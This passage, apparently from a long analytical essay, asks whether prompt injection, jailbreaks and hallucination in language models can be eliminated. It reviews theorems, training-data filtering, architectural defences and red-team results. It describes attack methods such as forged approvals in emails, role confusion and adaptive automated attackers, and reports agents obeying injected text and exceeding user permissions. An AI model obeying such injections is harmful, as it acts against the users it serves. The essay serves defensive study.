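| Rice's theorem | checker of a non-trivial semantic property | a program on which it gives a wrong verdict or none |
| Wolf and colleagues | model that meets the conditions | a prompt that makes it misbehave |
| Ball and colleagues, on prompts | varied source of innocent prompts | a model with harmful prompts that no much faster filter can distinguish from them |
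| Vassilev | finite set of guardrails | a prompt that evades it |

Rice's theorem guarantees only that any checker will fail on some model, whereas Wolf and colleagues' theorem applies to every model that meets its conditions and puts an upper limit on the prompt length an attacker needs. If someone showed that a particular commercial model met those conditions, nobody could object that the failing case was some other, artificial model. But whether a model meets them is an empirical question, and the evidence so far consists of experiments with stand-ins.

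Like Rice's theorem, the theorem about prompt filters limits what a checker can decide and relies on a specially constructed program. But Rice's theorem holds however much computation the checker can use, while a prompt filter may overcome its limit if it is given more computation.

### Removing the knowledge

Wolf and colleagues' theorem does not apply if the bad component is removed completely (α = 0), but ordinary safety training probably only makes that component rarer. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reviews attempts to remove abilities from finished models and concludes that this is extremely hard. "Unlearning" methods typically fail after a small amount of further training. A developer can instead filter the training data so that the model never acquires the dangerous knowledge. An attacker may still get past the model's safeguards but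 will obtain little dangerous information.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering out text on biology that could also help someone make a weapon. The filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training. On one version of a test of related but harmless knowledge, the filtered models did about as badly as random guessing, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. The models also withstood retraining on 300 million tokens of the missing subject matter, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could resist.

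Such resistance matters most for *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, because a developer can't force users to keep its filters running. But O'Brien and colleagues note that 300 million tokens is not many in absolute terms, and that someone able to retrain a model for 100 steps could probably continue for thousands. They think an attacker may find it harder to obtain good data than to do the extra training.

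Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, although 1.8 billion parameters is tiny by current standards. Restoring the lost ability took 13 times as much text as it did after a leading unlearning method. The filtered model did slightly worse in biology, so filtering can also weaken a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

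A much larger test came in October 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

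The share of tasks that the model failed therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but it still solved four in five. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored only 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Improvements elsewhere in training evidently added far more hacking ability than the filtering removed. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid extending the frontier of cyber capability with an open release. But the filtering did not get around the theorem, because most of the hacking ability remains in the model, where a jailbreak could elicit it.

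This is probably because hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept. Facts about a particular pathogen, by contrast, come from a few documents, and a model doesn't need them for most of its work. It may be impossible to make a model excellent at finding and fixing software flaws but unable to exploit them.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered the biology questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of the dangerous subject prevented this. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. They note that when an attacker can find the information by searching, the model may add little.

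Removal seems to work even less well for behaviour that requires no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other experiments in which models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than unfiltered models. They suggest that filtering can suppress precise knowledge but not general tendencies such as abusiveness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Those tendencies are also closest to what Wolf and colleagues tested, so the escape condition is hardest to meet for the behaviours that provide the most direct evidence for their theorem.

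## Whether a language model can separate instructions from data

Removing a dangerous ability does little against prompt injection, because the attacker relies on abilities that the user wants the model to have. An email assistant must be able to send messages, but it fails when it sends one on a stranger's orders. Many researchers trace this failure to the way language models take in text.

### One stream of tokens

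When someone asks an agent to summarise a web page, the software around the model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the page into one sequence of tokens. The model turns each token into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The word "send" gets the same embedding whether the user or the page's author wrote it. The model's layers then update these numbers through *attention*, in which each position draws information from other positions and weights some more than others. The developer's instructions and the page go through the same computation, and both affect what the model does next.

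Developers mark the parts of the sequence with *role tags*, which show whether text comes from, for example, the user or a tool such as a web browser. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well models distinguish text by these tags. They put identical passages inside different tags and trained a simple classifier to tell, from a model's internal state, which tag surrounded a passage. When they gave models text written like a user's message but tagged as a tool's output, the classifier usually labeled it as the user's, with average probabilities of 79% to 88% in three of the models. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

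The attacker in these tests had not forged any tags. The correct label was in the sequence, but the style of the text influenced the model more than the label did.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Databases once had a similar problem. Suppose a library's website lets visitors search for an author by pasting whatever they type into a command in the database language SQL. If a visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database may run it, which could delete the catalogue. This is SQL injection, and programmers can prevent it with *parameterised queries*. The website first sends the command with a gap where the name will go, and the database works out the command's structure before it fills the gap. If a visitor types SQL, the database then searches for an author with that text as their name.

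*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) points out that commands and data reach the database through separate channels, so the database never has to classify text as one or the other.

The fix works because SQL has a strict grammar and the database only has to compare the name with other names, without understanding it. A language model given a request such as "read this page and tell me if I need to do anything" must interpret the page, including any instructions on it, to answer. It also interprets the request and the page in the same computation, so the command is not fixed before the model processes the page.

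Bhattarai and Vu also offer a theorem, with only a sketch of a proof. According to the theorem, if a model learns to tell commands from data by their content alone, some text from an attacker will pass as a command "with non-zero probability". But that probability could be negligible. A rule of obeying only text that begins with a secret 128-bit password also depends on content alone, and a blind guess would match the password about once in 3 × 10^38 attempts. It is easier to accept their practical point that training a model to follow such a rule doesn't guarantee that it always will.

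### The Inseparability Theorem

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to prove that a model cannot separate instructions from data when both arrive in the same stream. Its Inseparability Theorem concerns models that process trusted and untrusted text together, with no enforced separation, and use the result to make control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request, use a tool or save something to memory.

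The security property they study is *Semantic-Faithful Control*. If s is the trusted instructions, and u and u′ are two pieces of untrusted text with the same meaning, then the property requires that

control decisions given (s, u) = control decisions given (s, u′)

For example, reformatting an untrusted web page must not change the probability that the agent sends an email, though the page's meaning may still influence that decision.

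This is a strange definition of safety from prompt injection, because a model that obeyed every instruction it found on a web page, however the instruction was phrased, would meet the definition perfectly. A model that almost never obeyed such instructions would fail to meet it if a change of spelling raised the probability of obeying from 0.0010% to 0.0011%.

The first part of the proof asks how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at a model's internal representations. If the two are equally common, then

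least possible error = ½ × (1 − TV)

TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of representations. It ranges from 0, when the sources produce identical distributions and the best guess is no better than a coin toss, to 1, when the distributions never overlap and perfect recognition is possible. At a distance of 0.9, the best possible guess is wrong 5% of the time.

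Pant and colleagues compared collections of system prompts (developers' standing instructions) with 50,000 messages from users, and found that the two distributions of tokens shared 52% to 55% of their probability. By the formula, someone who saw one token without its context would misjudge its source at least 26% of the time. But a model receives many tokens, and if they were independent draws from these distributions, 100 of them would reduce the error to less than one in 100,000. If an attacker copies a developer's prompt word for word, however, only the text's position and tags can indicate its source.

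The theorem therefore depends on the deeper layers of the network, where the representations reflect context. Pant and colleagues assume that trusted and untrusted text overlap there. They argue that a model which separated the two completely could not process them in the same space. This doesn't follow, because a network could reserve one number in each representation, set to 0 for trusted text and 1 for untrusted text, and use the rest for both. They accept that the theorem would not apply to a model with a permanent tag of this kind, so they in effect assume that training never produces one.

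Their evidence for the assumption comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and 300 texts from each source. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that can be small even when two distributions don't overlap. Ye and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that current models confuse sources, though they can't show that every model must.

The last part of the proof concerns training. The same message can appear in an enormous number of wordings, languages and formats, and training covers only finitely many, so correct behaviour on those does not guarantee correct behaviour on the rest. This is right, and it resembles the earlier point that for any finite set of tests, some program passes them all and fails everywhere else. But the proof then infers from "the defense cannot guarantee" equal decisions that the equality "fails". That does not follow, just as a student who has practised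 a hundred sums may well get the next one right without any guarantee of doing so.

The premises don't imply that a model will fail. Suppose a model reads everything in one stream, and its final layer refuses every request, whatever the earlier layers compute. It makes the same decision however the text is written, so it has the property. Nobody would want this model, but it shows that the theorem establishes only that finite training cannot certify the absence of failures. A worst-case result would be stronger, because it would prove that some failing input exists.

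Pant and colleagues add a proposition meant to connect changes inside the network to its behaviour. Under two further assumptions, which rule out models like the one that always refuses, almost every relevant internal change alters the control decisions at least slightly. "Almost every" applies to a continuous range of possible changes. An attacker can only choose among sequences of tokens, and the changes these produce could all be exceptions.

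They also tried five kinds of prompt injection on two small open models. Both models refused the harmful instructions every time, and only the length and framing of their replies changed, which they acknowledge is not a strict violation. The paper has stronger evidence in published attacks that turn refusals into compliance without changing the request's meaning. Those attacks show that particular models fail, but showing this doesn't require a theorem. The paper's conclusion that prompt injection will remain "an irreducible risk" in such systems may be correct, but the proof doesn't establish it.

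### Designs outside the theorem

Pant and colleagues exempt three kinds of design. The first processes trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, connected only through a restricted interface. The second puts hard barriers in the attention mechanism so that untrusted text cannot reach the computation behind control decisions. The third leaves those decisions to a policy engine outside the model.

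*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) comes close to using separate encoders for instructions and data. It gives every token two embeddings, one for use in instructions and one for use in data. It makes the data embedding by rotating each successive pair of numbers in the ordinary embedding by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The surrounding system chooses which embedding to use based on where the text came from, and nothing an attacker writes can change that choice. Both kinds of token then go through the same layers, however, so the model does not have two separate encoders.

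Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned several open models this way on ordinary instructions, without showing them any attacks. Prompt injections succeeded on average 4.9% of the time on one benchmark and 28.1% on another, compared with 14.7% and 45.6% for models that had only tags and a prompt explaining them. Pant and colleagues describe ASIDE as exactly the kind of separation their theorem calls for. If so, a design can provide that separation and still let more than a quarter of attacks succeed on a standard benchmark, because a model can obey injected text even when an unforgeable label marks where it came from.

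In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead adjusted the model's attention. A model has many *attention heads*, each of which gathers information in its own way. They gave every head a set of adjustable gates, which multiply the weight it places on text from each source by a number between 0 and 1. If a head divides its attention equally between the user's request and a web page, a gate of 0.1 on the page changes the shares to about 91% and 9%. Training sets each head's gates separately, so some heads can still place a lot of weight on the page while others place very little. A model with 70 billion parameters needs only 46,080 gates.

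They tested the gates by training another AI model to write injections and rewarding it when one succeeded. They compared the results with those for SecAlign, a leading defence that fine-tunes a model to follow the user's instructions rather than injected ones. The table gives the success rate of the strongest of these attackers.

| Model | No added defence | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
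| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

In the same test, the strongest attacker against GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial OpenAI model, succeeded 36% of the time. So a small open model with gates resisted these attacks better than a much newer commercial model.

Attackers with access to the model's internals did better. They still reached a 50% success rate against the gated GPT-OSS-20B, but needed about three times as much computation as without the gates. Shilov and colleagues say that no finite evaluation can establish security, because an attacker can adapt after seeing the defence.

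The gates had little effect on ordinary question answering, but on one benchmark of agent tasks they cut Llama's completion rate from 33.7% to 18.3%. When GPT-OSS-20B was asked to flag suspicious instructions in emails, the gates cut the share it caught from 11% to 3%. In the same study, models that used ASIDE almost completely lost the ability to operate tools.

These gates never close completely, so they are not the hard barrier that Pant and colleagues exempt. A complete barrier would create a different problem because, as they observe, a model that did not attend to outside text at the points where it forms its output could not respond to that text at all. A workable barrier would have to block the text's influence on some decisions, such as whether to send an email, while allowing its influence on others, such as the content of a summary.

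### When the task is to follow outside content

Some tasks require the agent to act on what outsiders write. For example, Shilov and colleagues note that installing a software package means following the instructions that come with it. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) centres its argument on this point. Suppose an agent handles travel refunds and receives an emailed request with a note that the head of department has approved it. Approvals usually arrive by email, so the note is in an appropriate place, and whether the agent should act on it depends on whether it is true.

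They prove a trade-off using this kind of case. If two situations look identical to the agent, but the approval is real in one and forged in the other, the agent must act with the same probability p in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − p, so lowering one failure rate raises the other by the same amount.

This argument applies equally to a model with perfectly separate encoders and to a human clerk, because it doesn't depend on a shared stream of tokens. It no longer holds if the agent can get evidence that distinguishes the two cases, for example by asking the user, checking a digital signature or looking up the approval in the company's records. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof doesn't show that indistinguishable pairs will always exist, because this depends on what a particular system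 can verify. They expect such pairs to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

Their experiments suggest that forged context is a serious weakness. They set up an email assistant whose user had asked it only to summarise messages, and had an AI attacker write emails meant to make it send a reply. With up to 15 revisions in each of three separate tries, the attacker succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Emails without these revisions succeeded in 0.67%.

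Training Llama with SecAlign to resist injection did not help it respect its user's limits. When told only to summarise, the SecAlign version replied to 88% of emails that falsely claimed the user's authorisation, while ordinary Llama replied to 54%.

Clearer instructions helped more. In another test with no attacker, a colleague's email contained a task the user had authorised and a request to contact an outsider, which the user had not authorised. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases. When the user said explicitly that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12%, and for two other models it fell to zero. Some failures that look like confusion about the source of an instruction are therefore confusion about what the user has permitted, and a better architecture would not fix them.

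### Forecasts and dissent

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. It said the nature of the attack makes deterministic guarantees "challenging", but was optimistic that finding attacks before outsiders do would keep reducing the risk. Its stated goal is for people to trust an agent as they would a competent, security-conscious colleague.

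The analogy fits the forged approval, which might fool a careful person too, better than it fits the simpler failures. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, gives the hypothetical example of a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then tells the worker to hand over the contents of the cash drawer. Almost any worker would refuse, because people judge a request by who is making it and what is normal in the setting. Schneier and Raghavan argue that current language models reduce all of this context to similarities between texts, which makes them much easier to fool than people.

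Schneier and Raghavan call prompt injection "an unsolvable problem" in that essay, but in the next paragraph they write "We honestly don't know" whether a model that takes commands and untrusted text through the same channel could be immune. The second statement is more defensible, given the state of the proofs. In a post of October 2025, the software developer Simon Willison quotes an earlier essay in which they said only that the problem "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs", because nothing marks the privileges of each token. In 2024, according to Slashdot's *Bruce Schneier Reminds LLM Engineers About the Risks of Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities*, Schneier expected that a researcher would someday work out how to separate the data and control paths.

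Others still expect models to become able to separate instructions from data, or at least leave room for it. Zverev and colleagues describe ASIDE as a path towards a principled solution. Ye and colleagues predict an endless game of "whack-a-mole" unless models come to recognise roles properly, which implies that it could end. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security organisation OWASP, also treats the problem as a missing mechanism. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he advises concentrating on limiting the damage until models and the software that runs them can enforce firm boundaries between privileges.

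A reader's comment on Schneier's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes marking every internal token with a sign that outsiders cannot type, and retraining the model from scratch on marked text. ASIDE tests a version of this idea, and its models did not become immune to prompt injection. But they learned to distinguish instructions from data only in fine-tuning, after most of their training was done. A model trained with the marks from the beginning might do better. However, as Zverev and colleagues explain, text from the web doesn't come labelled as instructions or data, so someone would have to supply the labels.

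## Controlled tests of how often the failures can be produced

Shilov and colleagues found that their strongest attacker got past the attention gates on Llama only 1% of the time. They couldn't say how well a better attacker would do, and no test can establish that. Tests do provide failure rates, which most of the proofs lack, but each rate applies only to inputs chosen in a particular way.

### What a clean result proves

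Suppose a tester draws 3,000 prompts independently from some source, and the model handles all of them correctly. If the model's failure rate on that source were 0.1%, its chance of getting through without a failure would have been 0.999^3,000, or just under 5%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. For n independent trials without a failure, the rule is approximately:

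failure rate < 3/n, with 95% confidence

If one of n trials fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so a single failure in 3,000 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.16%.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task may not be. If an attacker makes 200 attempts at each of 40 tasks and none of the 8,000 succeeds, the formula puts the failure rate below 0.04%. But if some tasks are much easier to attack than others, the test is closer to 40 trials than to 8,000, and it shows only that fewer than about 7% of such tasks are vulnerable.

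The limit also applies only to inputs drawn the same way as those tested. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested a published jailbreak on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with 200 harmful requests. In English it never worked, which by the formula puts its success rate below 1.5%. When the same requests were made in other languages, the jailbreak worked on 44% of them in Turkish, 45% in Chinese and 47.5% in Swahili, though no native speaker checked the automatic grading in Swahili.

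In English, the jailbreak even reduced compliance, since Sonnet 4 had complied with 6% of the same requests without it. Atil and colleagues suggest that the model recognised the attempt as an attack. Testing only in English would have given no statistical warning that this recognition was so much weaker in Turkish. The 1.5% limit was correct for English requests, but attackers can use other languages.

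A single success is much more conclusive, because it proves that a failing input exists and that someone with the tester's skill and budget can find it.

### Published defences against adaptive attackers

Reported attack success rates can be far below what a determined attacker achieves. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically against a fixed list of attacks or a weak automated search. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, put much more effort into the search, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers, who did at least as well.

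The original rates may have been correct for attackers who don't adapt to the defence, but the papers' readers took them to apply to attackers in general. Image researchers had made the same mistake earlier. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defences against adversarial examples by designing an attack for each one.

The retest shows that a near-zero success rate for old attacks is very weak evidence that a defence will stop new ones. It doesn't show that every defence must fail nine times in ten, because most of the 12 were research prototypes and nobody was watching the attackers' accounts or blocking the ones that kept trying. Anthropic cites the study in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 when it warns that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security.

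*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* found the same difference within a single study. Fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts on each model, and adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successes.

### Images and Go

The record for adversarial examples is longer than for the other failures because researchers have used the same benchmark for years. It consists of the CIFAR-10 photographs, with changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value. The leading classifier that Mahloujifar and colleagues considered in 2019 classified about 47% of photographs correctly under attack. The best classifiers reached 66% by 2021 and 74% in 2024, while accuracy on unaltered photographs was close to 100%.

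Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the 2024 model for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They measured how accuracy under attack grew with model size and with the amount and quality of training data, then extrapolated. The extrapolated accuracy levels off at about 90%, and they conclude that even getting far beyond 74% by scale alone is impractical.

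They also showed people the altered pictures that had fooled their model, and estimated that people would level off near 90% too. The reason is that a change of 8/255 is sometimes enough to turn a tiny, blurred picture of one thing into a picture of something else. The benchmark still counts the original label as correct, so a classifier that sees the altered picture as people do gets it "wrong". About ten of the 26 percentage points that separated the best model from a perfect score were therefore probably a fault in the benchmark, and the other 16 were real errors. (Zhang and Evans's lower limit of 82% assumed that future classifiers would make errors like those of existing ones.)

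Go avoids the problem of doubtful labels, because the rules determine who has won. An attack on a Go program tests the same kind of weakness as an adversarial example, though it isn't one in the strict sense, because the attacker plays a whole game instead of slightly altering an input. In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player, in more than 97% of games. Amateurs could beat this opponent, but it had learned to steer KataGo into a type of position that KataGo misjudged.

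Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways of repairing this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first, already used by KataGo's developers, was to add positions from the known attack to the program's training. A new attacker trained against that version won 91% of games. The second was to put a version of the program through nine rounds of attack and retraining, after which a new attacker won 81% of games. The third was to use a different type of neural network, and an attacker won 78% of games against that program.

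The defences worked against attacks that the programs had already faced, but a new attacker could find a variation that the training had not covered. This is discouraging because Go should be one of the easiest places to achieve robustness. The game is narrow and fully specified, the programs are superhuman on average, and they learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to beat them.

### What it costs to find a universal jailbreak

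The UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI, tests companies' safeguards by attacking them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it reported finding a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

AISI's experts compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. Jailbreaking the earlier one took 10 minutes, because a publicly known jailbreak worked. The later one took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

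Biology is among the most heavily defended subjects, and the improvement elsewhere was much smaller. In a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) gave AISI's figures as five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were hardly more resistant. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes robustness mostly to how much work a company puts into its safeguards.

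FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in California, measured that difference as a cost in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models with 1,000 attacks that a program assembled at random from known techniques and 500 that experts assembled from the same techniques. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The costs in the table are for the program's random search, and those for the last two models come from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

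| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

When experts chose the attacks instead of a random search, the share that were universal jailbreaks rose from 6% to 77% for Grok and from 2% to 46% for Gemini. If none of 1,000 random attacks is a universal jailbreak, the 3/n rule implies that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks are universal. That limit is a poor guide to a skilled attacker's success, since the experts' share for Gemini was 26 times the random share. The experts' attacks also failed against Fable 5 and Sol in this test, which is better evidence of robustness than the random search.

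On its own, FAR.AI's zero for OpenAI's model gives too favourable an impression. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, and those seem to have made the difference. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked those specific jailbreaks before releasing the model, so FAR.AI and AISI didn't test exactly the same system. But AISI expected further testing to find similar attacks.

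Companies have continued to improve their models since then. OpenAI reports that, in its own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures seem to cover only the models' own refusals, before separate classifiers check for anything the models let through.

Anthropic hired outside testers to look for ways around the cyber safeguards of Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. One firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no working attack program from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions the testers did get a working attack program, but a less capable model supplied the critical steps. The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to ask for information. It got useful answers to none of 100 harmful queries and to two of 100 queries that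 had both harmful and legitimate uses.

Some of the apparent improvement from AISI's seven hours to 74 hours without a universal jailbreak may reflect what the testers happened to try, since the testers and the subject were different. Not every measure improves with each release. When Anthropic sent its models plainly harmful requests without any jailbreak or its product's standing instructions, Fable 5.1 responded acceptably 94.7% of the time, down from 96.9% for Fable 5. With the instructions the company uses on its website, both models scored about 99.5%.

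Old jailbreaks do stop working. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that, of the known jailbreaks collected by the bug-bounty firm 0DIN, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, though testing on Fable 5 ended early.

The effort needed to produce a new jailbreak can also fall suddenly when an attack is automated, because an expert's time is then no longer the main requirement. AISI announced a fully automated attack that defeated a set of Anthropic's classifiers. In more than 3,700 hours of earlier attempts, human attackers had completely succeeded against those classifiers only once.

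Earlier research suggested that jailbreaking a model also makes its answers worse, which would limit what an attacker gains. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that this protection is disappearing. Across 28 jailbreaks, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%.

### Prompt injection after one attempt and after many

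Anthropic's September system card is unusually helpful on prompt injection because it gives results for fixed and adaptive attacks on the same models. Gray Swan built the fixed benchmark with several developers, AISI and AISI's American counterpart. It has 37 scenarios in which an agent might, for example, leak private data or make an unintended payment. Gray Swan took the 1,804 attacks from public competitions, choosing ones that had worked on several models.

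For the adaptive test, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets. It then gave the attacker 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer models. The "extra safeguards" in the table are detectors that check incoming content for injected instructions.

| Model | Fixed attacks: success within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts | Adaptive attacker: scenarios breached | With extra safeguards |
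|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 resisted the fixed attacks much better than any other developer's model. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of those models, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. Fable 5.1's result is based on only five successes in about 7,100 attempts. Within 15 attempts, attacks on it succeeded 4.1% of the time when it operated a graphical interface, 0.3% of the time in coding, and never when it used other tools.

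However, the adaptive attacker breached more than three-quarters of its coding scenarios, even though the fixed attacks had almost always failed in the same kind of work. Fable 5.1 was about six times as resistant as its predecessor to 15 fixed attacks, but it was scarcely better against the adaptive attacker, which succeeded on 9.3% of individual attempts, down from 9.7%. Someone who read only the fixed-attack results would conclude that Anthropic had nearly solved the problem between one release and the next.

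The ranking of the models also changes with the type of attack. Opus 5 did worse than Fable 5.1 on the fixed attacks but better against the adaptive attacker, which succeeded on 2.7% of its attempts against Opus 5. The adaptive attacker succeeded on only 0.3% of attempts against Sonnet 5, a less capable model, and breached seven scenarios.

Nine scenarios withstood all 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 9.3% chance of success, every scenario would almost certainly have been breached, so the weakness must be concentrated in the other scenarios. This matters when choosing what to let an agent do, because the average hides the difference between tasks that were fairly safe and tasks that were almost certain to fail under persistent attack.

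Anthropic calls the test deliberately permissive. A real attacker usually can't practise on the exact task, and someone who tries 200 times risks being noticed. But Gray Swan trained its attacker on older models, and an attacker trained on Fable 5.1 itself might do better. Independent researchers have obtained high success rates. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacker, for example, succeeded in 96.7% of email scenarios against Sonnet 4.6.

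The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says in its November update that prompt injection success rates have fallen over time. The table supports this for fixed attacks, but Gray Swan's benchmark changes as it adds attacks from new competitions. Schneier on Security earlier reported rates for Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for fifteen, apparently from a previous edition of this benchmark. By September the same model's rates were 0.4% and 4.8%. Nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks probably account for most of the increase.

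### Wrong answers and declined answers

Hallucination tests need no attacker, but their results are easy to misread for another reason. A model can give fewer wrong answers because it knows more or because it declines more often. The share of wrong answers can be split accordingly:

wrong = (1 − correct) × g

Here g is the number of questions a model answers wrongly, as a share of those it either answers wrongly or abstains on. It is 100% for a model that always guesses and 0% for one that abstains whenever it doesn't know the answer.

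The two OpenAI models that Kalai and colleagues compared on SimpleQA differ mainly in g, while two Google models differ only in knowledge. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scored the Google models in November 2025 on AA-Omniscience, its benchmark of 6,000 factual questions. The table gives rounded results for both pairs.

| Model | Benchmark | Correct | Wrong | Declined | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
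| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 21% | 77% | 3% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini | SimpleQA | 16% | 21% | 63% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AA-Omniscience | 37% | 55% | 8% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AA-Omniscience | 53% | 41% | 6% | 88% |

Gemini 3 Pro gave far fewer wrong answers than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was no more likely to decline when it could not answer correctly. We would therefore expect the two models to hallucinate equally often on questions that neither could answer. For someone who asks about obscure subjects, GPT-5-mini's tendency to decline to answer is more useful than Gemini 3 Pro's extra knowledge.

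Anthropic's September system card shows a change in the opposite direction. Claude Mythos 5.1 declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5, and its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error. Its extra wrong answers therefore roughly cancelled out its extra correct ones. Whether the newer model is worse depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which a single accuracy figure doesn't take into account.

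These percentages don't measure how often models err in everyday use. Benchmark writers look for hard questions, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. For example, SimpleQA's question writers had to revise any question that OpenAI's models answered correctly in all of several attempts. The questions also have short, definite answers, while many real requests call for long replies that may contain one false detail among dozens of true ones.

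### A floor, a decline or a rising price

If a failure could not be reduced below a certain rate, that rate should stop falling even as developers keep working on it. The image benchmark comes closest to this, but the predicted plateau at 90% accuracy is largely due to altered pictures that people also misread. The slow progress below that level seems to come more from a shortage of good methods, data and computing power than from a limit on what any classifier could do.

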